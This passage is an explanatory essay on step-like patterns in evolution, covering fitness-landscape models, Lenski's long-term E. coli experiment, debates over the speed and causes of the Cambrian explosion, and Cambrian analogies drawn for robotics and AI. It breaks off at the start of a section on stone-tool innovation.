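*The Evolutionary Unfolding of Complexity* (Crutchfield and van Nimwegen, 1999) calls the resulting pattern "epochal evolution", in which average fitness stays constant for long periods between rapid innovations. In the paper's example, each genotype is a string of 30 ones and zeros, divided into three blocks of ten. A string's fitness is the number of blocks that are entirely correct, so a block with nine correct digits adds no more than a block with none. Of roughly a billion possible strings, about 3.1 million have a fitness of 1, 3,069 have a fitness of 2, and only one has a fitness of 3.

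Crutchfield and van Nimwegen started with 250 random strings and gave each digit a 0.5 per cent chance of mutating per generation. The simulated population found its first correct block around generation 20, its second around generation 60 and its third around generation 170. Each discovery spread within about 10 to 30 generations. The waits probably grew longer because fewer blocks were left to complete. During each wait the population kept searching through new genotypes, but fitness measurements alone could not have revealed this.

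Average fitness can rise in steps even when no mutation is beneficial. *Adaptive evolution on neutral networks* considers landscapes in which every mutation is either neutral or strongly harmful. A population can reach a region where more mutations are neutral. Fewer offspring then carry harmful mutations, so average fitness rises even though the best individuals are no fitter than before.

### Slowing near saddle points

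A true peak should be rare in a landscape with millions of directions, because every possible mutation would have to be a step down. Saddle points, where the ground rises in some directions and falls in others, are much more common. Bakhtin and colleagues argue that large populations spend most of their time near saddle points with very few ways up. Selection removes harmful mutants, so the population stays close to its current genotype until a mutation takes it in one of the upward directions.

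If k beneficial mutations are available and each arises at a rate λ per individual, the wait for one of them is about 1/(kλN). The spread takes a time proportional to ln N. These are essentially the two times from the bacterial calculation, with kλ in place of ν and the survival chance left out. The saddle-point argument adds a reason to expect that some way up nearly always exists, so that a large population can keep improving without crossing any valleys. (Saddle points can also delay the training of a neural network, but there the cause is a nearly flat slope rather than a rare mutation.)

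By the same reasoning, progress should slow as a population nears a peak. Suppose ten improvements remain and can occur in any order. The first takes 1/(10λN) on average, the next 1/(9λN), and the last 1/(λN). The last takes about a third of the expected total time, even though each mutation is as likely as before.

Bakhtin and colleagues call punctuated equilibrium the default mode of evolution, but this depends on beneficial mutations being very rare. By their estimate, the ratio of harmful to beneficial mutations must be at least as large as the effective population size. An animal species might have an effective population of 100,000 and 10 million positions where a mutation could alter a protein. Each position has 19 alternatives, and if about half of these changes are harmful, the species could have at most about 1,000 beneficial mutations available and still meet the condition. That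 limit seems plausible for a well-adapted species, but it is an assumption rather than a measurement. Bakhtin and colleagues expect no stasis in advanced cancers, for example, where mutation rates are high and effective populations are small.

The term also has a much broader meaning in this model than in Eldredge and Gould's work. A step is one genotype replacing another, which doesn't require a lineage to split. It could take a few hundred generations and leave no mark on a skeleton. A fossil species might go through thousands of such steps during what a palaeontologist would call stasis.

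### Staying the same despite plenty of variation

A shortage of mutations can't fully explain stasis in fossils. Breeders can change the size and shape of many animals within a few generations, so the necessary variation is often already there. Stabilising selection, the pull towards an optimum in the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck equation, can keep a population with this variation the same until the optimum moves, because individuals far from the best value of a trait in either direction leave fewer offspring.

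The optimum may stay the same for millions of years partly because many species move when the climate changes. If a species follows its preferred habitat north or south, the conditions it lives in may hardly change.

Selection can also favour a form simply because it is common, for instance when individuals with unusual features struggle to find mates. Duran-Nebreda and colleagues describe a model of this effect. Fitness rises exponentially with a trait at a rate β, and J measures how strongly selection favours common forms. A new form can replace the old one only if it differs by at least

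Δz = (J − 1) ln(N) / β

Small improvements fail to spread because their advantage does not make up for being rare. In one simulation by Duran-Nebreda and colleagues, J is 1.2 and N is 1,000, so by this formula a single newcomer would need about four times the fitness of the common form to spread. Change therefore comes in large steps even when the underlying landscape is a smooth slope. The model shows that this mechanism could work, but Duran-Nebreda and colleagues acknowledge that such selection is hard to measure in nature, especially over geological time.

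A third explanation is gene flow between the populations of a species spread over many places. Each population adapts to local conditions, but migrants keep mixing their genes, so new local features tend to disappear. If one population stops interbreeding with the rest, its new features can last. This would explain why lasting change should coincide with the splitting of lineages, even if evolution does not speed up at a split.

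### Outside shocks

A change in the physical environment can end a stall by changing which traits work best, splitting a population into isolated groups or removing competitors. *On the multiscale dynamics of punctuated evolution* (Duran-Nebreda, Bentley and colleagues, 2024) gives two extreme examples. About 250 million years ago, huge volcanic eruptions in Siberia caused extinctions that eliminated about 95 per cent of all species. The Chicxulub meteorite, which struck near the Yucatán Peninsula 66 million years ago, led to the loss of 75 per cent of plants and animals and opened habitats for mammals.

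Milder shocks can also end stasis. The palaeontologist Elisabeth Vrba's "turnover pulse" hypothesis holds that climate shifts cause extinctions and new species in many lineages at about the same time. Simultaneous change in unrelated lineages would suggest an outside cause, because rare mutations would not be expected to arise in all of them at once. Duran-Nebreda and colleagues report in their review that detailed fossil studies often find this pattern. An outside shock explains only why stasis ended, so something else, such as stabilising selection, must have kept the species stable until then.

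### Cascades among species

Many species could also change together without a large shock if change in one disturbs the others. The physicists Per Bak and Kim Sneppen proposed a simple model of this in 1993. In the model, species form a ring, and each starts with a random fitness between 0 and 1. At every step, a new species with random fitness replaces the least fit one, and its two neighbours also get new random values to reflect the change in their surroundings.

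After many steps, nearly all the species have a fitness above about two-thirds, and most of the ring then stays unchanged for long periods. But a species that gets a new value below that level is likely to be replaced, which changes its neighbours too, and the changes can spread. The sizes of these avalanches follow a power law, so small ones are common, huge ones are rare, and no size is typical. Physicists call this self-organised criticality because the system reaches its critical state without anyone adjusting it. The model was attractive because extinctions in the fossil record also include many small events and a few enormous ones.

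That resemblance is weak evidence for the model, because many other processes also produce a few very large events. The biggest extinctions also seem to have had outside triggers, such as the Siberian eruptions. Duran-Nebreda and colleagues also criticise models in which a species dies out once enough of its neighbours have. They argue that losing those neighbours is an external catastrophe for the organisms involved, so it is odd to describe the result as change from within. Bakhtin and colleagues object that a single population can show stasis and rapid change without any criticality. Bak and Sneppen did show that a web of dependent species could turn a small disturbance into a large one, but not that most bursts in evolution began that way.

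### What simulated evolution can test

Many of these arguments rest on mathematical models, which simulations can check. Van Nimwegen and Crutchfield ran 250 simulations for each combination of settings to test their formula for how long a population takes, on average, to cross a fitness valley. The average times ranged from 10 to a million generations, and the formula predicted them accurately except when the valley was very shallow.

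Other simulations search for useful designs. A genetic algorithm is a program that scores a population of candidate designs, then copies, mixes and mutates the better ones to make the next generation. *Modeling the Evolution of Retina Neural Network* (Gong and Munro, 2020) used one to evolve simulated retinas, the layers of nerve cells at the back of the eye. Each run lasted 400 generations of 150 retinas. A retina's score depended mainly on how well a simple learning program could use its output to locate an edge. The best designs improved in abrupt jumps, separated by pauses of varying length in which their simulated genes did not change.

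These jumps partly reflect how the program worked. It carried the ten best designs unchanged into each new generation, so the top score could never fall. This made the top score a frontier record, meaning the best performance so far, which stays flat until a new attempt beats it. Even random numbers produce steps if one plots only the highest number so far. The median score of all 150 retinas, by contrast, did not change significantly. Crutchfield and van Nimwegen's strings are better evidence for punctuated evolution because the average fitness of the whole population rose in steps.

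In a simulation, researchers can change one condition at a time to see what matters. This can show that a mechanism is sufficient to produce a pattern, but not that the mechanism operates in nature. Gong and Munro point out that their scoring rule stayed fixed, whereas natural environments change, and that a new species in nature need not be fitter than its ancestors.

### Steps and a smooth curve in the same bacteria

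Richard Lenski's experiment with the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* is a test on living organisms. According to Michigan State University, it began on 24 February 1988 with 12 flasks. Every day, researchers move 1 per cent of each population into fresh liquid, where the bacteria double between six and seven times before the glucose runs out. The bacteria don't exchange genes, so they depend on new mutations. The researchers also regularly freeze samples, which they can later revive to compete against their descendants. In *Revisiting the Design of the Long-Term Evolution Experiment with Escherichia coli*, Lenski reports that the populations have reached 75,000 generations.

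In *Punctuated Evolution Caused by Selection of Rare Beneficial Mutations* (1996), Elena, Cooper and Lenski tracked the average cell size of one population for 3,000 generations, sampling it every 15 days, or about every 100 generations. The size hardly changed for a few hundred generations and then rose quickly by almost 30 per cent, as Scientific American's *Score One for Punk Eek* describes. After another pause it jumped again, and then it levelled off. The researchers concluded that rare beneficial mutations had swept through the population one after another, as in the waiting-time calculation. Lenski and Michael Travisano had reported similar steps in fitness in 1994.

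Critics objected that less frequent sampling would have made the growth in cell size look gradual. That is true, but the mutations would still have spread in the same way. Eldredge objected that he and Gould had meant their theory for sexually reproducing, multicellular animals. The jumps in cell size also did not involve a new species. The bacteria are a clear case of punctuated evolution, but they provide little evidence about whether animals change when their lineages split.

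Over a longer period, the steps give way to a smooth curve. Wiser, Ribeck and Lenski (2013) measured fitness over 50,000 generations by letting evolved bacteria compete with their ancestor. The average across populations rose ever more slowly but showed no sign of stopping. It closely followed a power law of the form

w = (1 + bt)^a

where w is fitness relative to the ancestor, t is the number of generations, and a and b are constants. For illustration, take a = 0.1 and b = 0.005. Fitness would then reach about 1.39 after 5,000 generations and 1.74 after 50,000. The last 45,000 generations would bring slightly less improvement than the first 5,000.

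In *Dynamics of Adaptation and Genome Evolution in a Long-Term Experiment* (2017), Lenski compares this formula, a power law, with one that has an upper limit on fitness. Both fitted the full data well. But when fitted to only the first 5,000 generations, the power law accurately predicted fitness up to generation 50,000, while the formula with a limit consistently predicted too little improvement.

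Sudden steps can add up to a smooth curve. In the waiting-time example, a population takes a step about once every 5,300 generations, counting both the wait and the spread. A chart of 10,000 generations would show one or two obvious jumps. A chart of 500,000 generations would show about 95, and if each brought the same percentage gain, they would look like a nearly straight line on a logarithmic scale. Averaging several populations smooths the line further. In Lenski's bacteria the gains also shrink as fitness rises, which bends the line. A smooth long-run trend is therefore no evidence that the underlying process is gradual, and a population that changes in steps over a short period can still follow a predictable trend over a long one.

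The cause of the smooth curve is also hard to infer from its shape. *The impact of macroscopic epistasis on long-term evolutionary dynamics* (2014) examines whether mutations in this experiment change one another's effects. The slowdown in fitness gains alone was hardly enough to distinguish between the competing models, including some in which mutations do not interact directly.

Barrick and colleagues sequenced bacteria from one population at several points. By generation 20,000, the bacteria had accumulated 45 mutations at a nearly constant rate, even though fitness gains had slowed sharply. Several tests indicated that almost all of these mutations were beneficial. The simple waiting-time model is a good guide to why the early steps occur, but it doesn't predict this combination. If later mutations bring smaller advantages, they should also survive less often and spread more slowly, so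 the genome should change more slowly too. Barrick and colleagues suggest that clonal interference may help to explain the steady rate.

### The long wait for citrate

The liquid in the flasks had always contained citrate as well as glucose, but *E. coli* normally cannot take up citrate when oxygen is present. After more than 30,000 generations, one of the 12 populations evolved the ability to use it. The cause may have been a single, extremely rare mutation that could have happened at any time, or earlier mutations might have been needed to make the change possible.

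Zachary Blount, who worked with Lenski, tested these explanations by reviving frozen bacteria from different stages of that population's history and looking for new citrate users. Lenski reports that Blount tested more than 40 trillion cells. Neither the 10 trillion ancestral cells nor the bacteria from early generations produced any, but bacteria from generation 20,000 onwards produced 19 citrate users.

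If all the cells had been equally likely to produce a citrate user, and each case had been independent, the chance that none of the 19 came from the ancestral quarter would be about 1 in 240. The replays are therefore strong evidence that something in the population's history had made the change more likely. They do not alone show which earlier mutations mattered, or that the change was impossible for the ancestor.

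Someone tracking only citrate use would have seen no change for the first 30,000 generations, although the population was becoming better prepared to evolve it during that time. The smooth curve of average fitness didn't reveal this preparation either. It could be used to predict how well the bacteria would compete for glucose, but not that one population would start to use a different food.

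## The Cambrian explosion

The Cambrian explosion is the appearance of most major animal groups in the fossil record within a few tens of millions of years, starting around 540 million years ago. It is probably the best-known burst in the history of life, and people who write about technology often compare periods of fast progress to it. It involved nearly every branch of the animal tree, whereas Eldredge's trilobites and Lenski's bacteria changed one species or one population at a time. Biologists still disagree about how fast the explosion was and how much of it happened in the Cambrian.

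Biologists call the major groups of animals phyla, and each has its own basic body plan. Arthropods, such as insects, spiders and crabs, have jointed legs and a hard outer skeleton. Chordates, which include all vertebrates, have a stiff rod along the back at some stage of life. Most phyla are bilaterians, animals with a left and right side as well as a front and back end. Sponges, jellyfish and comb jellies are not bilaterians.

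### What appeared, and when

The Cambrian Period followed the Ediacaran about 538.8 million years ago, but the first animals are older. *Survival and selection biases in early animal evolution* (Budd and Mann, 2020) dates five stages in the appearance of animals, which are the five earliest fossil entries in this table.

| Million years ago | Event |
|---|---|
| 571 | Frond-shaped organisms in Newfoundland, probably early animals or their close relatives |
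| 566 | Trails in Newfoundland that suggest an animal with muscles |
| 556 | Trails in northern Russia that look like the work of bilaterians |
| 546 | More complex burrows in Namibia |
| 538.8 | Start of the Cambrian |
| 535 | Mineralised spines in Siberia, probably from relatives of today's arrow worms |
| 521 | Trilobites, and the first rich Cambrian deposits of soft-bodied animals |
| 513.5 | The Sinsk event, a mass extinction |
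| 512 | The soft-bodied animals of Huayuan, in southern China |
| 508 | The soft-bodied animals of the Burgess Shale, in Canada |

*Changes in metazoan functional diversity across the Cambrian Radiation* (Murphy, Penny and colleagues, 2025) places the end of the explosion at the Sinsk event. By that date, the explosion lasted about 25 million years if it began with the Cambrian, and more than twice as long if it began with the first fronds.

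There may also have been more than one burst. Zhuravlev and Wood (2018), in *The two phases of the Cambrian Explosion*, counted 430 species with skeletons from Siberia. Most were early offshoots of the lines leading to modern molluscs, brachiopods (shelled animals that look like clams) and their relatives. These offshoots appeared about 542 million years ago and diversified, but they never regained their former variety after the Sinsk extinction event. The modern groups of molluscs and brachiopods appeared about 537 million years ago but didn't spread rapidly until about 522 million years ago. This evidence covers only animals with hard parts from one region.

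### Why this is not punctuated equilibrium

Punctuated equilibrium is a theory about single species, each of which forms within thousands of years. The Cambrian explosion involved whole groups of animals and took thousands of times longer. A broad estimate of the extinction rate for marine invertebrates is 0.25 per species per million years, which means a species lasts 4 million years on average. A line of descent could therefore have passed through about six species between the start of the Cambrian and the Sinsk event.

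Each of those six species could have followed Eldredge and Gould's pattern or changed slowly throughout. The fossils would show an explosion either way, so the suddenness of the explosion is not evidence for or against punctuated equilibrium.

The Cambrian explosion might still be a case of punctuated evolution, the broader step-like pattern, if body plans changed quickly and then settled down. Establishing this would require showing that evolution was faster at the start than afterwards.

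### How fast did the animals change?

Cambrian fossils are too sparse to show rates of evolution directly. In *Rates of phenotypic and genomic evolution during the Cambrian explosion*, Lee, Soubrier and Edgecombe (2013) worked mainly from living arthropods instead. They built a family tree, estimated how much anatomy and DNA had changed along each branch, and used fossils to estimate how long each branch had lasted. They then divided the change by the time to get a rate for each branch.

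During the explosion, arthropod anatomy changed about 4 times as fast as it did later, and arthropod genes about 5.5 times as fast. Many lineages evolved quickly at the same time, which Lee and colleagues found more unusual than the speed.

These modest increases in evolutionary rate would explain a lot. In a 2013 article for The Conversation, *Evolution's big bang explained and it's slower than predicted*, Lee pointed out that evolving five times faster for 20 million years produces as much change as 100 million years at the normal rate. By comparison, whales and bats may have needed only 65 million years to diverge from a small, shrew-like ancestor. Mammals that colonise islands also evolve a few times faster than their mainland relatives, so ordinary natural selection can reach such speeds.

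The rates depend on the assumed age of the arthropods, because the same change spread over more time gives a lower rate. Lee and colleagues tried origins from 542 to 650 million years ago and found that the early rates did not change substantially. Budd and Mann stress that an older origin still made the initial burst smaller.

### Why surviving groups look fast at the start

Even if the measurements are right, they come from an unusual sample: groups that survived. *History is written by the victors* (Budd and Mann, 2018) shows that groups which survive for hundreds of millions of years tend to have started with a burst of new species, even if nothing special caused it.

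Their model gives every species the same constant chance of splitting into two, λ, and the same constant chance of dying out, μ. A new group starts as one species, and most such groups soon disappear by bad luck. A group that happens to split early is less vulnerable. If s is the chance that one species leaves any descendants today, then two species have a chance of 1 − (1 − s)², or 2s − s². This is 2 − s times the chance for one species. Early splits are therefore over-represented among the survivors by the same factor, and the rate at which new species first appear in them is

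initial rate = (2 − s) λ

In Budd and Mann's example, a group has lasted 500 million years and has 10,000 living species. Each species has a 0.5 chance per million years of dying out and a 0.5107 chance of splitting, so the underlying growth rate is only 0.0107. Only 2.1 per cent of groups with these rates survive the full 500 million years. The initial growth rate among the survivors is about 1.01 per species per million years, nearly 100 times the underlying rate. There are no extinctions to subtract at the very start, because a group that loses its only species does not survive.

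Even when the chances of a lineage splitting or dying out stay constant, the groups that survive show a large early burst followed by a slowdown. Anyone who studied only those groups might look for a cause of each. Biologists call this survivorship bias "the push of the past". Budd and Mann argue that any group that lasts must have an early burst, so it needs no special invention to explain it.

A second bias comes from choosing to study large groups. Some groups end up with far more species than average, again by luck, and these tend to have produced many of their surviving branches early. In Budd and Mann's simulations, about 10 per cent of surviving groups were at least twice the expected size. Arthropods are an obvious candidate for this bias, since, according to Lee, they make up more than 80 per cent of animal life.

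Budd and Mann re-examined the arthropod data and found that the rate of new surviving branches fell over time, much as the rates of anatomical and genetic change did, so each new branch came with a roughly constant amount of change. They suggest three possible explanations: the arthropods may be older than the fossils indicate, the software may mishandle the rapid early branching of a large group, or branching and change may really be linked.

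These biases weaken the case that early animals evolved unusually fast, but they don't settle the question. They directly affect estimates of the number of species or branches. They affect estimates of anatomical change only if the formation of new species brings extra change, and fossils and family trees don't provide clear evidence that it does. The biases apply to any old surviving group, no matter when it began, so they can't explain why so many groups began at about the same time. Budd and Mann themselves think the fossils record a real expansion of the bilaterians.

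### Genes and traits on three timescales

*Metazoan diversification characterized by elevated rates of evolution* (Guo, Roper-Smith and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest test so far, covering animals from 16 phyla. It estimates rates of evolution from 203 genes and 2,232 physical traits, most of them recorded as present or absent, to find when evolution was fastest and which kinds of trait were changing at the time.

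On their main timescale, the genes changed fastest in the middle of the Ediacaran. The highest rate, about twice the average, was on the branch leading to all bilaterians. Physical traits changed fastest from the late Ediacaran to the very beginning of the Cambrian. Most of the branches where traits changed exceptionally fast fall in the 10 million years just before the Cambrian.

The data give little support for the idea that changes in genes caused the changes in bodies, even though the genetic peak came first. Differences in the rate of genetic change accounted for only 7 per cent of the variation in the rate of trait change between branches. Guo and colleagues also grouped the branches into intervals of 10 million years and found no reliable sign that one rate followed the other. However, the 203 genes may not represent the whole genome, and a trait could depend on a few changes that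 an average over so many genes would hide.

Guo and colleagues repeated the analysis with three rival sets of dates. Carlisle and colleagues proposed the main one in 2024 and dos Reis and colleagues an older one in 2015. The third uses Budd and Mann's much younger dates. (The Tonian and Cryogenian are the two periods before the Ediacaran, which began about 635 million years ago.)

| Dates from | Origin of animals | Origin of bilaterians | Genes change fastest | Traits change fastest |
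|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlisle and colleagues | Early to middle Ediacaran | Middle to late Ediacaran | Middle to late Ediacaran | Near the start of the Cambrian |
| dos Reis and colleagues | Tonian or Cryogenian | Late Cryogenian to early Ediacaran | Middle to late Ediacaran | Near the start of the Cambrian |
| Budd and Mann | 565 million years ago | 545 million years ago | Early Cambrian | Near the start of the Cambrian |

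The peak for traits is therefore fairly secure, while the peak for genes depends on which dates are right. The third analysis only partly tests Budd and Mann's view, because it changed the ages of four early branching points and kept the main timescale for the rest. The three analyses are also not independent measurements of the same history. Budd and Mann argue that the earliest dates in the 2015 study mostly reflect the age limits it assumed from fossils, and only slightly reflect the genetic data.

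Even on the shortest timescale, peak rates were generally only about ten times the background level. Some branches evolved much faster. The branch leading to arthropods had the highest trait rate on the tree, about 91 times the average of the model's clock, so arthropods are a poor guide to animals in general. Guo and colleagues conclude that animal body plans needed tens of millions of years of fairly fast evolution rather than extreme speed, and that their results "do not support the hypothesis of a Cambrian explosion in evolutionary rate". They propose an Ediacaran burst of new traits, followed by a late Ediacaran and early Cambrian burst in ecology and species numbers.

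The later slowdown is much less certain. The share of the sampled lineages already in existence rises from 4.6 per cent 600 million years ago to 67.7 per cent 500 million years ago, because biologists chose the species to work out how the oldest branches are related. The tree therefore consists mostly of long, undivided branches in more recent times. If a trait appears and then disappears along such a branch, neither change is counted, and any short burst of change is averaged over the whole branch. Guo and colleagues have "no confidence" in the slowdown after about 500 to 400 million years ago, and they criticise the earlier studies for the same reason. If the later rates are too low, estimates of how many times faster early animals evolved than later ones are too high, including the 2013 figures for arthropods.

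There is therefore good evidence that the rate of change rose, but not that it fell back to near-stasis, which a step-like pattern also requires. Using Budd and Mann's dates does not remove the survivorship bias either, because every branch in the gene data leads to a living species.

### What could have caused it?

Biologists have proposed many causes, and several could be parts of one process. Animals first needed a way to build varied bodies. More oxygen could then have supported larger and more active ones. Once some animals could hunt and burrow, they changed conditions for all the others, and better senses and hard skeletons would have helped both hunters and prey. To test parts of this account, Guo and colleagues estimated when different groups of traits changed fastest. They used five overlapping groups: development, feeding, locomotion, nervous system and features that fossilise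 well.

#### A developmental toolkit

An animal builds its body by switching the same genes on and off in different places and at different times. Short stretches of DNA called enhancers help control this. In a 2026 Nautilus interview, *Where Does Novelty Come From?*, the palaeobiologist Douglas Erwin describes "distal" enhancers, which can sit tens of thousands of DNA letters from their gene and let it be reused in many parts of the body. He says that all animals have had them for about 600 million years, but that sponges and jellyfish don't use them, while vertebrates, molluscs and other complex animals use them constantly.

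Erwin calls such a step "potentiation", a change that has little effect when it happens but makes a later novelty possible. The earlier mutations that prepared one of Lenski's bacterial populations to use citrate are a small-scale example.

The 2026 timing evidence favours this part of the account. Developmental traits reached high rates before the other groups did, and they were the only group with a very high rate on the branch leading to all animals. But this evidence is indirect, because Guo and colleagues did not measure when the enhancers evolved. The traits in this group include cell types, ways of reproducing and larval forms, which are products of gene regulation.

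#### Oxygen

Oxygen is an attractive explanation because it could have affected many lineages at once. The timing evidence neither confirms it nor rules it out, because none of the five groups of traits measures a response to oxygen and the study did not compare evolutionary rates with oxygen levels.

In one version of the idea, the ancestors of the modern phyla lived for tens of millions of years as tiny animals that rarely fossilised, until rising oxygen let them grow larger. Budd and Mann object that this would require many separate lineages to become large and complex at about the same time. Other large animals already lived in the Ediacaran, so it would also be odd if no bilaterian from a modern group had grown large by then.

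#### Predation and burrowing

Microbial mats covered much of the Ediacaran sea floor. Burrowing animals broke up the mats and let oxygen into the sediment, which destroyed some habitats and created others. Predation could have had a similar effect by favouring prey that could flee, hide or grow armour, and then predators that could overcome these defences. This would create a feedback, because each change in one species alters the selection pressures on others.

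Feeding and locomotion traits changed fastest at the very end of the Ediacaran or the beginning of the Cambrian, and the large-scale transformation of the sea floor came later, during the Cambrian. This delay seems to count against the idea that burrowing drove the changes in anatomy, although some delay was unavoidable because animals had to evolve the means to burrow before they could transform the sea floor. The feedback could still have driven the later spread of new species. Murphy and colleagues found that among Siberian animals with skeletons, the variety of ways of life rose before the number of species did, which fits an early stage of new traits followed by diversification.

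#### Vision and nervous systems

The idea that eyes set off the explosion is popular because its logic is easy to follow. An animal that can see can chase food and flee predators. The Natural History Museum's *Eyes on the prize* describes most major animal groups as appearing in the 15 million years after vision evolved.

The rate evidence counts against this idea more than against the others. Guo and colleagues consider the nervous-system results perhaps the least compatible with the fossils. The very high rates fall on a few short branches, where a small error in the dates makes a large difference to the rate. Different passages of their paper also place the peak in the middle Ediacaran, the late Ediacaran and the early Cambrian. These results are too uncertain to rule out a role for better senses, especially as the group covers all nerves and sense organs, not only eyes. But trilobites,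 the earliest animals with well-preserved eyes, appear in the record about 521 million years ago, well after the peak in trait change, so vision of that quality probably came too late to have started the process.

#### Mineral skeletons

Animals with shells or other hard parts are much more likely to leave fossils. If many old lineages evolved skeletons at about the same time, they could therefore seem to have originated together. The Burgess Shale preserved soft bodies too, so it can be used to estimate how many animals are missing from ordinary rock. *Extraordinary fossils reveal the nature of Cambrian life* (2015) recounts that the palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris found that only about 14 per cent of the shale's genera, and perhaps 2 per cent of its individual animals, would have been preserved in ordinary Cambrian rock.

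Skeletons therefore partly explain why animals appear so suddenly in the fossil record, but they can't account for the fast evolution that researchers infer from living animals. Skeletons and other traits that help animals fossilise were also changing quickly before skeletons became common.

### How new fossils move the burst

A new fossil find can only move a group's first known appearance earlier, unless someone redates the rock or reclassifies the fossil. A burst in the fossil record may therefore spread out or move back in time as collecting continues. How far it could move depends on how long each group existed before its oldest known fossil.

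Budd and Mann estimated this delay from the order in which the five stages in their chronology appear as fossils. Each stage is a subgroup of the one before, so the order in which they must have evolved is known. The fossils appear in that order, about 10 million years apart. If the delays had been very long and unrelated, all 120 possible orders would have been about equally likely. In 100,000 simulations for each assumed delay, the correct order became very unlikely once the average delay exceeded about 10 million years. The fossil record should therefore be off by millions of years, but not by a hundred million.

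*The dawn of the Phanerozoic*, published by Li, Wei and colleagues in April 2026, describes more than 700 fossils from the Jiangchuan rocks of Yunnan, in south-west China, which date from the last part of the Ediacaran. They include worms with guts and a comb jelly. The most important are relatives of starfish and acorn worms, which are the oldest known deuterostomes, the branch of the bilaterians that also contains vertebrates. Until then, palaeontologists had only four disputed genera of bilaterian bodies from the Ediacaran. Li and colleagues suggest that the collection could be called a "Cambrian-type" assemblage from before the Cambrian.

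The number of fossils makes the evidence for variety look stronger than it is. About 500 of the specimens are algae, and 185 belong to one kind of worm. The claim about starfish relatives rests mainly on four specimens, along with some perforated tubes that resemble the homes of Cambrian acorn worms. The comb jelly and one of the worms are each known from a single specimen.

If the identifications are correct, at least some of the main divisions among bilaterians happened before the Cambrian. In 2020, Budd and Mann wrote that nobody had found an indisputable body fossil of a modern bilaterian group in the Ediacaran. The new fossils count against that statement but fit their estimated delay, since they move the date back only from 535 million years ago to before 538.8 million. They provide little evidence about whether animals existed 100 million years earlier.

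Li and colleagues think such animals may have been missing because few known Ediacaran rocks preserve soft bodies as thin films of carbon, as the Jiangchuan rocks and the Burgess Shale do. More finds from the same time would move the burst back into the Ediacaran without making it slower. To show that it was slower, palaeontologists would need to find bilaterians in much older rocks. Budd and Mann point out that the older Lantian and Weng'an rocks of China have produced no widely accepted bilaterians, even though the Weng'an rocks preserve tiny balls of cells.

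A smaller gap lies just after the boundary. Most of the undisputed fossils of segmented animals, such as arthropods and ringed worms, date from about 521 million years ago or later. *Dawn of segmented bilaterians unveiled by soft-bodied fossils in microbial pseudomorphs* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports several kinds of segmented animals, a few millimetres long, from the lowest Cambrian rocks of South China. Microbes had replaced the soft bodies and kept their shape. The journal's reviewers found the preservation convincing but wanted a better argument that the animals were truly segmented, since many worms only have rings on the surface. Palaeontologists had also known large worms from this time only by their burrows, until *Centimeter-wide worm-like fossils from the lowest Cambrian of South China* (2017) described one more than 26 centimetres long.

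Fossils are also changing accounts of how the explosion ended. A quarry at Huayuan has produced 153 species from 16 major groups, all from shortly after the Sinsk extinction, and Nature Asia's *Palaeontology* (2026) reports that 59 per cent of them are new to science. Quanta Magazine (2026) adds that these species come from only a fraction of the tens of thousands of fossils at the site. Because one quarry can add some 90 species, a graph of known species over time partly reflects where people have dug. The Sinsk event still looks real, but the graph alone can't show how complete the collapse was.

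### The Cambrian comparison in robotics and AI

The roboticist Gill Pratt, who had run a robotics competition for the US defence research agency DARPA, suggested in *Is a Cambrian Explosion Coming for Robotics?* (2015) that robots were about to diversify as animals once had. He mentioned vision as one of the more provocative explanations of the original explosion. A blog summary, *Robotics* (2015), lists eight trends that Pratt expected to drive the change in robots. Five are exponential growth in computing, data storage or communication, and the others include better batteries and better design tools.

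The trends make robots easier to build, much as oxygen may have made large animals possible, but they do not explain why there should be an explosion. Steady exponential growth has no moment when it takes off, so something else would have to turn gradual improvement in hardware into a sudden increase in what robots can do.

Pratt proposed that robots connected to the internet could share what they learn, so that each would benefit from the experience of all the others. Deep learning, which trains large neural networks on examples, could turn this experience into general skills. More capable robots would find more uses, which would produce more experience to share. Engineers can test this mechanism by measuring whether robots learn faster as the shared pool of experience grows. The Cambrian explosion did not work this way, because animals could not pass traits such as eyes to other lineages.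 Each lineage had to evolve its own improvements or inherit them from its ancestors.

According to Afflictor's *Is A Cambrian Explosion Coming For Robotics?*, Pratt also said the takeoff depended on solving the "generalizable knowledge representation problem", or how a robot can store what it learns in a form that works in new situations. This is the most useful part of the forecast because it identifies a specific problem that has to be solved first. The Cambrian comparison does not help estimate how long that will take.

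The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li relies more heavily on the biology. Li's talk *With Spatial Intelligence, AI Will Understand The Real World* (2024) opens with an ocean that was dark 540 million years ago because nothing could see. In VoiceTube's transcript, Li says that sight is thought to have led to the Cambrian explosion, and then describes how nervous systems evolved, seeing became understanding, and understanding led to action and intelligence. Li argues that machines should likewise learn to perceive and act in three-dimensional space.

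This account proposes a cause as well as a pattern, but the biological evidence for it is weak. Li (2025) calls trilobites the first organisms able to sense light, but they appeared about 20 million years after the scene described in the talk, and according to the Natural History Museum, some earlier animals could probably tell light from dark. Nervous systems did not need eyes to evolve either. Jellyfish have nerves, and their lineage split from ours before bilaterians existed.

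None of this counts against Li's engineering proposal. A robot that can judge distances and predict how objects will move should be better at handling them, whatever happened in the Cambrian. Only work with robots can show whether that ability would also bring a sudden increase in the number of things they can do. In July 2026, the introduction to an interview with Li, *Fei-Fei Li on Spatial Intelligence and Robotics*, still described a true understanding of the physical world as one of AI's biggest unsolved problems.

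A more useful parallel is the delay between a new trait and its effects. Erwin separates novelty, the origin of a new feature, from innovation, its later success. He says the idea came from economic historians, who distinguish an invention from a product that makes money. Grasses appeared about 55 million years ago but were ecologically unimportant for a long time before they covered whole landscapes. Nautilus asked Erwin whether potentiating steps, which make a novelty possible, can be identified before the novelty appears, and he said no. If he is right, biologists can say that distal enhancers prepared the way for complex animals only because they know what came next. Engineers who think machine vision or shared learning will play the same part lack that knowledge.

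## Leaps and refinements in human creativity and technology

Early humans often made the same kinds of stone tools for very long periods and then, in a comparatively short time, made many new ones. Researchers have usually looked for an outside cause, such as a change in the climate or the human brain. *Evolution in leaps* (Kolodny, Creanza and Feldman, 2015) used a simulation to show that such bursts can also arise because some inventions lead to many others.

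### How one invention leads to others

Ten tools can form 45 pairs. An eleventh tool adds 10 pairs, while a hundred-and-first would add 100. If inventors can combine any number of tools at once, each new tool roughly doubles the number of combinations, from 1,023 with ten tools to 2,047 with eleven. Most combinations are useless, but if a small, fixed share work, a new tool is worth more to a society that already has many.

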